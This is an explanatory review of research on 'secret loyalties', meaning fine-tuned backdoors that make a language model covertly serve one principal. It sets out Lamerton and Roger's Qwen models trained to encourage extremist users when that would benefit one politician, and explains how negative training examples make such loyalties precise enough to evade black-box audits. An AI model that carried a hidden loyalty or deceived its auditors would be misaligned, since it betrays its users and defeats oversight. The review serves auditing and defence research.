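# Can fine-tuning bind a conditional behaviour to one specific principal?

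## What it means to bind a behaviour to one principal

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer politely or to refuse certain requests. It can also teach a *conditional behaviour*, which appears only when the input meets some condition. A harmless example is a customer-service model that switches to Spanish when a customer writes in Spanish.

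Some conditional behaviours depend on a particular person, company or state. A model might criticise one firm's products less harshly than others, or encourage a user's plan only when it would benefit one politician. Researchers call the party whose interests such behaviour is meant to serve the *principal*. The training examples show the model acting one way when the principal is involved and another way otherwise, but they don't determine what the model learns. It may learn a rule about that principal in a particular position, such as the one who stands to gain. Or it may learn a looser rule and show the behaviour whenever a text mentions roughly the right sort of politician and plan. The two rules can produce identical outputs on the training examples, but they differ on new inputs. The difference matters because a model with the looser rule may end up serving the principal's rivals.

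### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A *backdoor* is a hidden conditional behaviour trained into a model. Its *activation condition* is whatever is meant to bring out the behaviour. In the simplest backdoors, this is a fixed phrase called a *trigger*. A meaningless string of characters works as well as a name.

A *secret loyalty* is more ambitious. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, used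 the term mainly with the leaders of AI projects in mind.

That addition affects which real cases count. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended. It seems to have arisen because the model had information about who made it. The behaviour was undisclosed and centred on one person, but if nobody trained it in, it falls outside the stricter wording.

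Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty shows, from only those containing a single password or signal to every conversation, each of which the model assesses for a chance to help the principal. *Action space breadth* is the range of things the model may then do, from one act fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal.

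A password that triggers one fixed act is narrow on both dimensions and amounts to an ordinary backdoor. The model needs no representation of the principal, because the attacker worked out beforehand which act would help. But if activation is broader, so that the behaviour should appear whenever an ordinary conversation offers A an advantage, the model has to represent the difference between conversations in which A gains and those in which somebody else does.

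Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models of this in-between kind, which favour one politician when a user's extreme views would benefit that politician. They define a *narrow secret loyalty* by its effect, which is to make outputs that favour the principal measurably more probable than in the original model, and only when the activation condition is present. By contrast, the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a backdoor as a reflex and argues that loyalty requires the model to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and to be disposed to advance those interests.

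If loyalty means pursuing a goal, the essay is right by definition, but a model that has acted loyally in every test so far may not contain any such goal. Kwon and colleagues also allow for this possibility. They want interpretability researchers, who study models' inner workings, to look for an entity with "special action-guiding status relative to controls", but warn that narrow loyalties may rely on direct statistical associations, which would leave researchers less to find.

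### Roles, fillers and one pair of sentences

A *role* is a position in a structure, and a *filler* is the thing that occupies it. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) offers "president" as a role and Bill Clinton as its filler. Events have roles too: somebody acts, somebody gains, somebody gets hurt. Take these two sentences, where A is the principal and B is anyone else:

- The user will harm B to help A.
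- The user will harm A to help B.

The two sentences use the same words, but A is the beneficiary and B the victim in the first, and their roles are swapped in the second. A model trained to encourage plans that help A should encourage the first plan but not the second, which is an attack on its own principal. *Binding* means representing which item fills which role, not only which items are present.

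Language models store information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them, but the sum doesn't record which item fills which role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for "dogs jump". Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. One classic solution is to use tensor products, which multiply each item's vector by the vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding the results.

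Without binding, the model learns only a *diffuse association* between cues and a behaviour. This link spreads to similar cues and does not depend on roles, which can be a problem for the attacker too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that plants bugs whenever it detects signs of American software. They point out that such a cue might trigger the behaviour so often that the developer's own evaluations would catch it.

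*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models represent roles, using 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It compared the models' internal vectors for each sentence with those for a passive version that kept the meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swapped the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the original was closer to the version with the roles swapped, whereas human raters judged it closer to the passive version.

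Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did track the roles, but the researchers could test these only in BERT, the smallest of the four models. All four are now old, and none had been fine-tuned. The overall similarity of two vectors is also only a rough guide to what a network can do with them. Still, in a model like these, a behaviour tied to most of the vector would respond in almost the same way to both sentences of the pair.

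McCoy and colleagues studied newer, larger models and found much more structure. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". So at least some large models have the means for binding, but this experiment doesn't show whether a fine-tuned behaviour uses them.

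Models also confuse roles in practice, even when the loyalty is open and stated in the prompt. *Loyal Agents* (2026), on agents that protect a client's interests against other parties, calls loyalty "relational and role-conditioned" because the model must judge whose interests it represents. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent prompted to guard its principal's private information sometimes refused the principal's own requests, such as help with a self-review, because it mistook the principal for the opposing party. The error was less frequent when each message had a one-line tag identifying which party the agent was talking to.

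### A toy model with a threshold

A toy model makes the difference concrete. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no real network. Suppose every text gets two scores. The principal cue measures how closely anyone in the text resembles A, and if the text mentions several people the highest score counts. The condition cue is 1 if a user announces a plan to harm one person for another's benefit, and 0 otherwise. The behaviour fires when

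principal cue + condition cue > 1.5

A scores 1, a politician similar to A scores 0.8, and a distant one scores 0.2. In the last two rows of the table, B is the distant politician.

| Text | Sum | Fires above 1.5? | Fires above 1.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions A, no plan | 1.0 | no | no |
| Plan involving A | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| Plan involving the similar politician | 1.8 | yes | no |
| Plan involving the distant politician | 1.2 | no | no |
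| "The user will harm B to help A" | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| "The user will harm A to help B" | 2.0 | yes | yes |

With the threshold at 1.5, the behaviour needs both cues and stays off for the distant politician. An auditor who tested only him would conclude that the behaviour belongs to A alone, but the similar politician also triggers it, with a score of 1.8.

Raising the threshold to 1.9 fixes this. In real training, *negative examples* can have the same effect. These resemble the target case but show ordinary behaviour, for instance the same conversation with another politician in it.

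The two sentences at the bottom of the table still have the same sum, 2.0, so no threshold can separate them. Different weights don't help either. Even if B gets his own weight, positive or negative, and the rule adds up everyone in the text instead of taking the highest score, the totals still match because each sentence contains A once, B once and one plan. Any rule whose only input is the list of items present will give both sentences the same output, because their lists are identical.

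Changing what the principal cue measures does help. If it scores only the person who *gains*, "The user will harm B to help A" gets 1 + 1 = 2.0, and the exchanged sentence gets 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which is below either threshold.

A single detector for "A gains" would be enough for this repair, without a general ability to combine any person with any role. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store every pairing of word and position separately, because the number of pairings would be enormous. But a loyalty to one principal needs only one pairing, which fine-tuning might supply.

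### Three tests

The toy model suggests three questions to ask about a fine-tuned model, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Lamerton and Roger use *principal selectivity* to measure whether the behaviour stays off for other principals. It is 1 minus the share of conversations in which the behaviour appears when the activation condition holds but the politician is the wrong one. *Activation selectivity* is the same calculation for conversations with the right politician but without the activation condition.

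Both figures depend on which cases go into the test. In the toy model with the threshold at 1.5, principal selectivity is 100% on a test set containing only distant politicians. If half of them are replaced with similar politicians, the same model scores 50%. A high score is most informative when the wrong principals in the test are the ones easiest to confuse with A.

**Does the behaviour change when the roles are exchanged?** The sentence pair is the basic version of this test. One precaution is to vary the word order. A comes last in the first sentence, so a rule such as "fire if A is the last name" would tell the two sentences apart without tracking who benefits. Adding "To help A, the user will harm B" catches this, since it reverses the order of the names but keeps the roles. Denning and colleagues also guarded against such shortcuts by using twelve sentence structures in a second experiment,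 so that no single shortcut would work for all of them.

The other precaution is to choose a B whose gain doesn't set off the behaviour by itself. If B is the similar politician, even the repaired toy model gives "the user will harm A to help B" a sum of 1.8 and fires at the lower threshold. It fires because it responds to B as it does to A, but the result looks like indifference to roles.

If A gains in every training example, the name and the role always occur together. The model can then fit the data by learning only the name, and its performance on that data won't reveal the problem. *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (2019) describes a demanding test of binding in neural networks, which uses fillers that never appeared in training or pairings that break the correlations in the training data. A conversation in which A is the victim is one such pairing.

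**Does the behaviour carry over to new descriptions of the same principal?** People refer to a politician by office, by nickname, or as "the senator who wrote the housing bill". If the behaviour is bound to the person, it should survive the change of wording. If such a description scores 0.7 in the toy model, the sum is 1.7, so the behaviour fires at the old threshold of 1.5 but not at 1.9, the threshold that excludes the similar politician. No threshold can admit this description of A and still exclude the similar politician, who scores 0.8. To get both right, the model has to connect the description to A using what it knows about A, regardless of surface resemblance. A tester should check beforehand that the model knows whom the description refers to, because otherwise a failure may only show that it doesn't.

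With its threshold at 1.9, the original toy model is a sharp association. It has perfect principal selectivity against both of the other politicians, but it gives the same response when A becomes the victim and none when the text describes A without naming him. An auditor who ran only the test with other principals would wrongly conclude that the model is loyal to A, because that test can't distinguish loyalty from a reaction to his name next to a plan to hurt someone.

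### Looking inside the model

All three tests use only outputs, but researchers can also examine what happens between input and output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, that every layer adds to. By the later layers, the vector at the end of "the user will harm B to help A" can hold information about the whole sentence, perhaps including who gains.

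A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from these vectors. The exchanged pair is necessary here too, because if A gains in every sentence that mentions him, a probe for "A gains" can score perfectly just by detecting that A is mentioned.

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the behaviour depends on it. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal vectors along a direction taken from a probe built on questions from earlier work on detecting such models. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender would not normally know the trigger.

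*Activation patching* tests for dependence directly. A researcher runs the model on both sentences of the pair, then reruns it on "the user will harm A to help B" with some of its internal vectors replaced by those from "the user will harm B to help A". If the behaviour now appears, the replacement vectors carry something it depends on. A whole vector encodes much more than the roles, so an edit that changes only the role, like the one McCoy and colleagues made with "clever", is stronger evidence. If the association is diffuse, the behaviour is the same in both runs, and patching has no difference to explain. It therefore makes sense to swap the roles in the text first, and to patch only if the output changes.

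## A model trained to favour one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested directly whether fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to one person. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of freely downloadable chat models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The three models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned each model to encourage users who wanted to do something extreme and harmful to benefit one real politician, called A in their paper. In all other conversations, the model had to keep behaving like an ordinary assistant.

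Chat models normally refuse such users, so the trained behaviour is largely a matter of not refusing. That makes it harder to interpret than a habit of recommending one company's products. A model may encourage an extremist because the plan would help A, because fine-tuning has weakened its refusals in general, or because it was too small to refuse reliably even before fine-tuning.

### The training and test conversations

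The training data contained three kinds of conversation. In the positive examples, a user with extreme views wants to help A, and the assistant encourages the plan, sometimes with practical steps. In one kind of negative example, a user with extreme views wants to help a different politician, and the assistant refuses. In the other, which lacks the activation condition, a supporter of A who feels helpless asks what someone like them can do, and the assistant suggests advocacy groups.

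Lamerton and Roger also trained a second 7B model on positive examples alone. Comparing the two 7B models shows what the negative examples contribute.

Each model then went through 500 new conversations. In 200, an extreme user wanted to help A, so the behaviour should appear. In 100, the conversation concerned A but the user had no extreme views. In another 100, an extreme user wanted to act *against* A. In the last 100, an extreme user supported one of eight other politicians. A separate language model judged whether the behaviour had appeared.

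The activation rate is the share of the first 200 conversations in which the behaviour appeared. Each selectivity is, as before, 1 minus the share of misfires. Activation selectivity is calculated from the next 200 conversations, and principal selectivity from the last 100.

The set used to measure activation selectivity mixes conversations with users who don't hold extreme views and conversations with extreme users who want to hurt A. Only the second kind tests whether the behaviour depends on A's role. A model that showed the behaviour in all 100 of those conversations and in none of the others would still score 50%, so the average can hide a complete failure to distinguish helping A from hurting A.

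### High scores with negative examples

The three models trained with negative examples showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations where they should have. Their principal selectivity was 99–100%, meaning that each misfired at most once in 100 conversations about other politicians. Even a perfect score on 100 conversations is compatible with a true misfire rate of nearly 4%, but that is still far below 70%.

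Lamerton and Roger then diluted the training data with ordinary conversations, so that poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the total. The activation rate fell only to 56–65%, and principal selectivity was 100% at all three levels.

These scores come from test conversations that resemble the training data. To test the models in other conversations, Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic that plays a user over several turns. They told it who the principal was and what condition activated the behaviour. The three main models showed the behaviour in 8 to 10 of 20 conversations, but the original 1.5B model, which had received no loyalty training, produced loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. In the 1.5B and 7B transcripts, Lamerton and Roger found it hard to tell loyalty to A from a general willingness to encourage extremism. The link to A was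 clearer in the 32B transcripts.

The diluted models hardly responded to Petri, with 3 activations in 300 conversations. So they had not learned a rule that covers any extremist who wants to help A. The behaviour also depended on something about how the training conversations were written. A behaviour that seldom appears will also seldom appear for the wrong person, so a selectivity of 100% is informative only where the activation rate, measured on the same kind of conversation, is well above zero.

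Other tests gave less clear evidence that the loyalty was specific to A. Lamerton and Roger took the 7B model trained with negative examples and tried to elicit the loyalty with methods such as direct questions and prewritten openings to the model's answers. They succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts for A and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of four other politicians, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports an outside re-test of the 1.5B model with different decoy politicians, in which principal selectivity was 74% rather than 99%.

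Without knowledge of the principal or the condition, auditors who could only converse with the models found very little.

### What happens without them

The 7B model trained only on positive examples learned the intended behaviour just as well, but it showed the behaviour in many conversations where it should not have. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the range of true rates consistent with each count.

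| Test conversations | Behaviour appeared | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme user, A gains | 154 of 200 (77%) | 71–82% |
| Extreme user, against A | 39 of 100 | 30–49% |
| Extreme user, another politician gains | 19 of 100 | 13–28% |
| No extreme views | 5 of 100 | 2–11% |

Principal selectivity is therefore 81%. Activation selectivity is 78%, because the model misfired in 44 of the 200 conversations without the condition. Nearly all of those misfires occurred in conversations with users who wanted to harm the politician the model was supposed to serve.

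Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned something like "extreme content concerning A" rather than extreme content that benefits A. This is close to the toy threshold model of the previous section, which adds up cues regardless of roles. But a rule insensitive to roles should fire about as often when A is the target as when A gains, and this model fired about half as often when A was the target.

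The drop could be explained by the model having a crude grasp of who benefits, but it could also be explained by the users' tone. Users who want to help A probably speak more warmly of A than users who want to hurt A. A model could learn to respond to extreme language combined with warmth towards A without representing a beneficiary. Ruling this out would require pairs of conversations that swap only the roles and keep the emotional language the same. The conversations against A were not matched in that way.

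The misfires for other politicians fell unevenly across the eight people in the test:

| Other politician | Behaviour appeared | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| B2 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| B3 | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| B4 | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| B5 | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| B6 | 2 of 23 | 9% |
| B7 | 1 of 14 | 7% |
| B8 | 0 of 11 | 0% |

B1 accounts for 9 of the 19 misfires but only 17 of the 100 conversations. According to Lamerton and Roger, the politicians near the top share political characteristics with A, and those near the bottom are more distant. They describe the result as loyalty to the category of politicians who resemble A.

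The overall principal selectivity of 81% depends heavily on this mix. Without B1, the model misfired in 10 of 83 conversations, for a selectivity of 88%, but on B1 alone selectivity was 47%. An attacker would care more about B1 than about the average, since a politician similar to A may well be A's nearest rival.

Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, drawn from all their models, and disagreed with five. All five were false alarms, and three of them were among ten conversations that the judge had marked as misfires for another politician. If the same three-in-ten error rate applies to the positive-only model, about 13 of its 19 misfires are real, and its principal selectivity rises to about 87%.

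The pattern among the eight politicians is less certain than the total. If the six or so false alarms all concerned B1, the real count for B1 would be 3 of 17, not much above the rate for the others. There is no particular reason to expect that, and the ordering makes sense. But one politician had only four conversations and another only six, so the pattern should be tested again with larger samples and a measure of similarity chosen beforehand.

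The count of 39 misfires against A seems more reliable. The hand check covered six conversations that the judge had marked as misfires without the condition, and all six verdicts were right. Some doubt remains because the judge was instructed to look for encouragement of acts that *benefit* A. The instructions list encouragement that benefits one of A's opponents as an edge case but don't specify a verdict for it.

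An earlier round of tests gave a similar result for other politicians but a very different one for the activation condition. The positive-only model had a principal selectivity of 82% but an activation selectivity of only 26%. The models trained with negative examples scored 93–100% on the principal and 73–85% on the condition. Every model in that round distinguished politicians better than situations. A politician's name usually appears in the text in a few words, while judging whether the user is extreme and whether A would gain takes more reading.

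### Comparison with a fixed phrase

To compare the loyalty with an ordinary backdoor, Lamerton and Roger trained another copy of the 7B model to respond to one odd sentence about a sunset with a declaration of love for A. The model went from ignoring the sentence to responding every time in fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty needed the whole training set of about 60,000 examples to reach an activation rate of 70–77%.

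Shortly after the backdoor began to work every time, the model also declared its love for A in 21% of conversations *without* the trigger. This rate fell to 1% as training continued. So even with a fixed trigger phrase, the model first learned to give the response too often, and only later restricted it to conversations containing the phrase. The positive-only loyalty may resemble that early stage, except that its training contained nothing to correct the overuse.

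Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference in training needs to the complexity of the behaviour, since learning to encourage a user through a long conversation takes more training than learning to repeat one sentence. That is plausible, but the conditions also differed. One model had to spot a string of words, while the other had to work out whether an extreme user's plan would help A. A fairer comparison would pair the fixed trigger phrase with the complicated behaviour, or the complicated condition with repeating the fixed sentence.

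Nor does the backdoor test any link to A, whose name appears only in its output.

### What negative examples teach

Negative examples clearly work, at least on tests that resemble the training data. What the model learns from them is less clear.

The model might learn the intended rule, which requires A to be the one who gains. It might instead keep a loose rule about politicians like A and add exceptions for the people in the negative examples. Or it might learn to show the behaviour only when A's name appears, whatever A's role. As long as all three rules fit the training examples, training does not favour the intended one.

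Knowing whether the eight politicians in the test also appeared in the negative training examples would help narrow this down. The test conversations were new, but they could still have concerned politicians from those examples. Lamerton and Roger offer details of the training data on request.

If the eight did appear in training, the near-perfect scores show that refusals generalised to new conversations about people for whom the model had been trained to refuse. Learning a list of exceptions would be enough to produce those scores. Another politician who is similar to A but not on the list might trigger the behaviour as often as B1 did in the positive-only model.

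If the eight politicians did not appear in the training data, the result is stronger, because the model would have learned to refuse for them from training on other politicians, and memorising a list of names could not produce that. The result would still not show that the model represents A as the beneficiary, because a model that only detected A's name would also refuse for all eight.

The four politicians in the direct questioning described above were not among these eight. The 7B model showed the behaviour for each of them 2 to 4 times in 50 attempts, whereas the original 7B model never showed loyalty to A in 150 similar attempts. The behaviour may still extend slightly to other names. The leading questions could also have produced these results, since a model trained to talk like a partisan may go along with whatever name the auditor supplies.

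Some evidence suggests that the negative examples had a much broader effect than correcting a list of names. In general Petri audits for hidden objectives, run with no information about A, the models trained with negative examples usually behaved better than the original models, while the positive-only model did not. Thousands of examples of an assistant refusing extremists apparently taught the models to refuse extremists, with A as the exception. This fits the explanation that the models learned a sharp cue for A at least as well as the explanation that they learned a new understanding of who benefits.

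Lamerton and Roger also suspect that negative examples reduce the behaviour where it should appear. In the Petri conversations with full information, the positive-only model showed it in 14 of 20 cases and the 7B model with negative examples in 10 of 20. The difference is too small to establish much with these samples, but one would expect such a trade-off if learning to refuse for B1 makes the model slightly more likely to refuse for everyone similar to B1, including A.

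### Will misgeneralisation stop an attacker?

Training *misgeneralises* when a model learns a rule that fits the examples but leads to unintended behaviour elsewhere. Banerjee, who wrote *AI Integrity* with Aarne, argued in 2026 that misgeneralisation probably won't do much to stop people from installing secret loyalties.

Banerjee sees little evidence that a loyalty to one politician will spread more broadly in practice, and cites Lamerton and Roger's work as one of two cases in which a loyalty behaved as intended without spreading. Banerjee's case for the risk draws on a well-known experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Similarly, a model trained to serve Kim Jong Un in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions might learn to support authoritarian regimes in general,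 which would make the loyalty too obvious to be useful to an attacker.

On the held-out conversations, that description fits the three models trained with negative examples, but not the positive-only model. That model's loyalty spreads from A to politicians like A, which is the Kim Jong Un example on a small scale. Its 39 misfires in 100 conversations against A are arguably worse, because in those the model encourages people who want to hurt its own principal.

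So the evidence supports a weaker claim than Banerjee's. Misgeneralisation does not necessarily stop an attacker who foresees the likely confusions and trains against them. Foreseeing them is fairly easy with one politician and one kind of behaviour. If the model must instead act loyally in many situations and choose what to do in each, there are far more similar cases where it should not favour the principal, and nobody has shown that a manageable set of negative examples covers them.

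Besides spreading too far, the behaviour can fail to appear. The diluted models almost never showed it in Petri's conversations, and an attacker also fails if the loyal model does nothing in real use. Banerjee expects more capable models to do better, and the 32B model was the most selective in the earlier round of tests. Current models are far more capable than any Qwen-2.5 model and may learn the intended rule from fewer examples, but tests on three sizes from that one old family can't settle whether they do.

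Banerjee also points out that defenders have a fairly short list of suspects, perhaps 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes all the insiders at AI companies. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each name. Because the positive-only model's behaviour leaks to B1, an auditor who tried B1 would see it in about half the conversations. The auditor might then accuse B1's supporters, but the result could also lead them to the loyalty to A. Negative examples in the training data make the loyalty more precise and remove such clues, so the auditor would have to try A, under roughly the right condition, to find anything.

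### Small experiments from July 2026

Several people tried variations on Lamerton and Roger's design at the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a research sprint that Apart Research and Formation Research ran from 24 to 26 July. They used small models and few test cases, and published the results themselves, so the results are more useful as sources of ideas than as evidence about language models in general.

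One participant, xero91, repeated the basic result with different principals. xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* describes ten versions of the 1.5B Qwen model, each slanting its answers on one narrow topic towards a different principal: four states, two companies, two ideologies, a political leader and an AI executive. Principal selectivity was 100% for all ten. Activation selectivity ranged from 50% to 100%, so some versions kept to the right principal but often ignored the condition, as in Lamerton and Roger's earlier tests.

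xero91 gives no number of test cases, but activation rates such as 0.917 and 0.833 are what one gets from 11 and 10 out of 12. If the tests with wrong principals were equally small, a perfect score would be compatible with a true misfire rate above 20%. Each principal also came with its own topic. If the topic changed along with the principal in those tests, the model could have reached 100% by responding to the topic alone.

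2vane, in *LoyalLens*, asked a different question: does a loyal model treat the principal's interests as a reason to act, or does it merely like the principal? Suppose a model has to choose between two options, one of which favours the principal. 2vane models the strength of its preference for that option as

y = α + β·m + γ·c

where m measures the principal's stake in the decision and c is a further variable. A large α means that the model leans towards the principal whatever is at stake. A large β means that it leans further as the principal stands to gain more. If a model favours A equally over a cup of coffee and over an election, it has a high α and a β of zero.

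In two families of small models trained with fictional principals, 2vane found that the models favoured their principal but were not sensitive to how much was at stake for that principal. This bears on the question in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* of whether a model gives its principal a special status when deciding how to act. Here the models seem to have just favoured the principal's name. But models with under 2 billion parameters may be poor at weighing stakes for anyone. The result would be more informative if the same models did respond to stakes for someone else, such as the user.

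2vane also trained a probe to tell each loyal model from a control model whose training data differed by only about 120 tokens of answers. The probe separated the two perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. This means that fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal vectors even on prompts far from those it was meant to affect, though not necessarily in a way that affects its answers. A probe for one principal did not work for another, so there was no sign of a common internal marker of loyalty.

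The One-Sided Gates project is the most useful of these experiments for the question of exceptions. bookxd (2026), in *r2_data*, trained the 7B Qwen model to recommend a fictional software vendor, Quillory, to users in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Quillory was one of six fictional vendors, so a model with no preference would pick it about 17% of the time. The test used 59 prompts and changed one detail at a time.

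When the prompt named no industry, the model recommended Quillory 80% of the time. Naming a regulated industry made almost no difference, but naming an unregulated one, such as landscape gardening or coffee roasting, cut the share by 37 points. The model had learned to favour Quillory by default and to do so less often for users in unregulated industries. A tester who compared regulated industries only with prompts that named no industry would have concluded that the preference was unconditional.

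A single training run can mislead, though. When bookxd (2026), in *r2_rep*, repeated the experiment with a smaller set of conversations shown more often, the effect moved to the other side. A control with no loyalty was also trained (bookxd, 2026, *c0_matched*). The table shows how many percentage points Quillory's share changed when each detail was added to the prompt.

| Detail added | Main model | Repeat | Control |
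|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated industry from training | −1.7 | +16.9 | −1.7 |
| Other regulated industry | −5.2 | +8.5 | +5.2 |
| Unregulated industry | −37.3 | −13.6 | −3.4 |
| Irrelevant identifier | 0.0 | −13.6 | +3.5 |

In the repeat, only the 16.9-point rise is statistically significant, and just barely. An irrelevant identifier moved the share by almost as much. The control in the table shows nothing unusual, but bookxd reports that one in three control runs, which differed only in random seed, produced a "significant" condition where none existed. Prompt wording can matter even more. In a model with no loyalty, a clause hinting at one vendor's advertised strengths moved that vendor's share by up to 41.5 points.

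This problem affects Lamerton and Roger's comparison less than it would if the scores differed by only a few points. The models trained with negative examples scored at least 99% at all three sizes, while the positive-only model scored 81%. But there was only one positive-only model, and a model from another run might leak more or less, or to different politicians.

Their test sets also lack a neutral case like the prompts with no industry. Every extreme user wants to help or hurt a politician. Adding users with equally extreme plans to help a company, a relative or nobody in particular would show what the model does when neither A nor a familiar alternative is present. If the model refuses, the behaviour needs A. If it encourages the plan, its supposed loyalty to A is a general willingness to help extremists, with exceptions for other politicians that it learned from the negative examples.

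## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model often encouraged extremists who wanted to act against its own principal. It reacted to the right elements without distinguishing how they were related. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks can't explain how people keep track of such relations unless the networks merely imitate a system of symbols.

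Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against *connectionism*, which models the mind as a network of simple units that pass activation to one another along weighted connections. Today's language models descend from such networks. On the rival *classical* view, the mind thinks by manipulating symbols, which combine into larger symbols much as words combine into sentences.

### The argument

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity*: having one ability goes along with having others of related structure.
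2. If thoughts have parts, this is what one would expect. Both thoughts consist of the same three parts, put together by the same rule, so whoever has what the first requires also has what the second requires.
3. In a network with a separate unit for each thought, nothing links the two. A network could contain one unit and lack the other. A connectionist may decide to consider only networks that contain both, but must then explain why nature builds only those.
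4. So connectionists face a dilemma. Either their networks leave systematicity unexplained, or the networks implement a symbol system, in which case the symbols do the explaining and the network is only the hardware.

To show how strange an unsystematic mind would be, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine somebody who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, and would bet against finding a creature that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square. They allow exceptions for stimuli that an animal may recognise as an unanalysed whole, such as the shape of a predator.

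Systematicity is easy to confuse with productivity and compositionality. *Productivity* is the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody has ever exercised it in full, so the claim that people have it depends on treating their limited memory and time as incidental, which many connectionists refused to do. Systematicity is the safer premise because it concerns short sentences that everyone understands. *Compositionality* means that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to every sentence in which it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". A trigger phrase resembles an idiom in this respect, because its effect need not be related to what its words mean elsewhere.

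### Labels for roles

Separate units for John-as-lover and John-as-loved would let a network distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this repair can fail when a sentence describes two events. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates units for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people acted on, loving, and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same units. Finer labels, such as John-as-the-one-who-loves-Mary, would separate these two sentences, but a network that represented everything this way would need about as many labels as there are sentences.

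The same problem affects the repaired toy model in the first section, which scored only the person who gains. Consider two short texts, where C is another politician who doesn't resemble A:

- The user will harm B to help A. A new law will help C.
- The user will harm B to help C. A new law will help A.

Each text contains a harmful plan and a gain for A, so the repaired rule scores both 2.0 and fires on both. In the second text, the model encourages violence on C's behalf because A happens to benefit from a law. The model would still have passed the test with exchanged roles, so passing that test isn't enough.

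A label for "A gains from the user's harmful plan" also fixes this, and a narrow loyalty needs few such labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to the number of labels applies more strongly to broad loyalties, which would need separate labels for advantages to A in contracts, code, appointments and anything else the model comes across. This suggests that a narrow loyalty can work tolerably well without being systematic, while a broad one probably can't.

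### Do the parts of a vector do anything?

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that the 1988 argument proves too much. As it stands, it applies to every network, including one built to run a symbol system, which all sides agree can handle structured meaning. He traced the mistake to the networks in Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, where each concept has its own fixed place. Such a network can combine concepts only by activating all their places at once, which loses their roles, just as adding vectors does. This problem goes away if the pattern for John can vary with John's position in the sentence.

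Paul Smolensky had already proposed a network of this kind, in which the vector for a sentence is a sum of tensor products. The next section explains this method. He argued that such a vector has constituents, since a simple calculation can recover them from it.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) denied that Smolensky's component vectors were constituents in the sense that matters. Writing "John loves the girl" involves writing "John", but a network can produce Smolensky's vector for the sentence without producing the vector for "John", just as someone can write "12" without writing the 5 and the 7 that add up to it. They argued that a vector that isn't there can't cause anything, so the network's processing can't depend on it.

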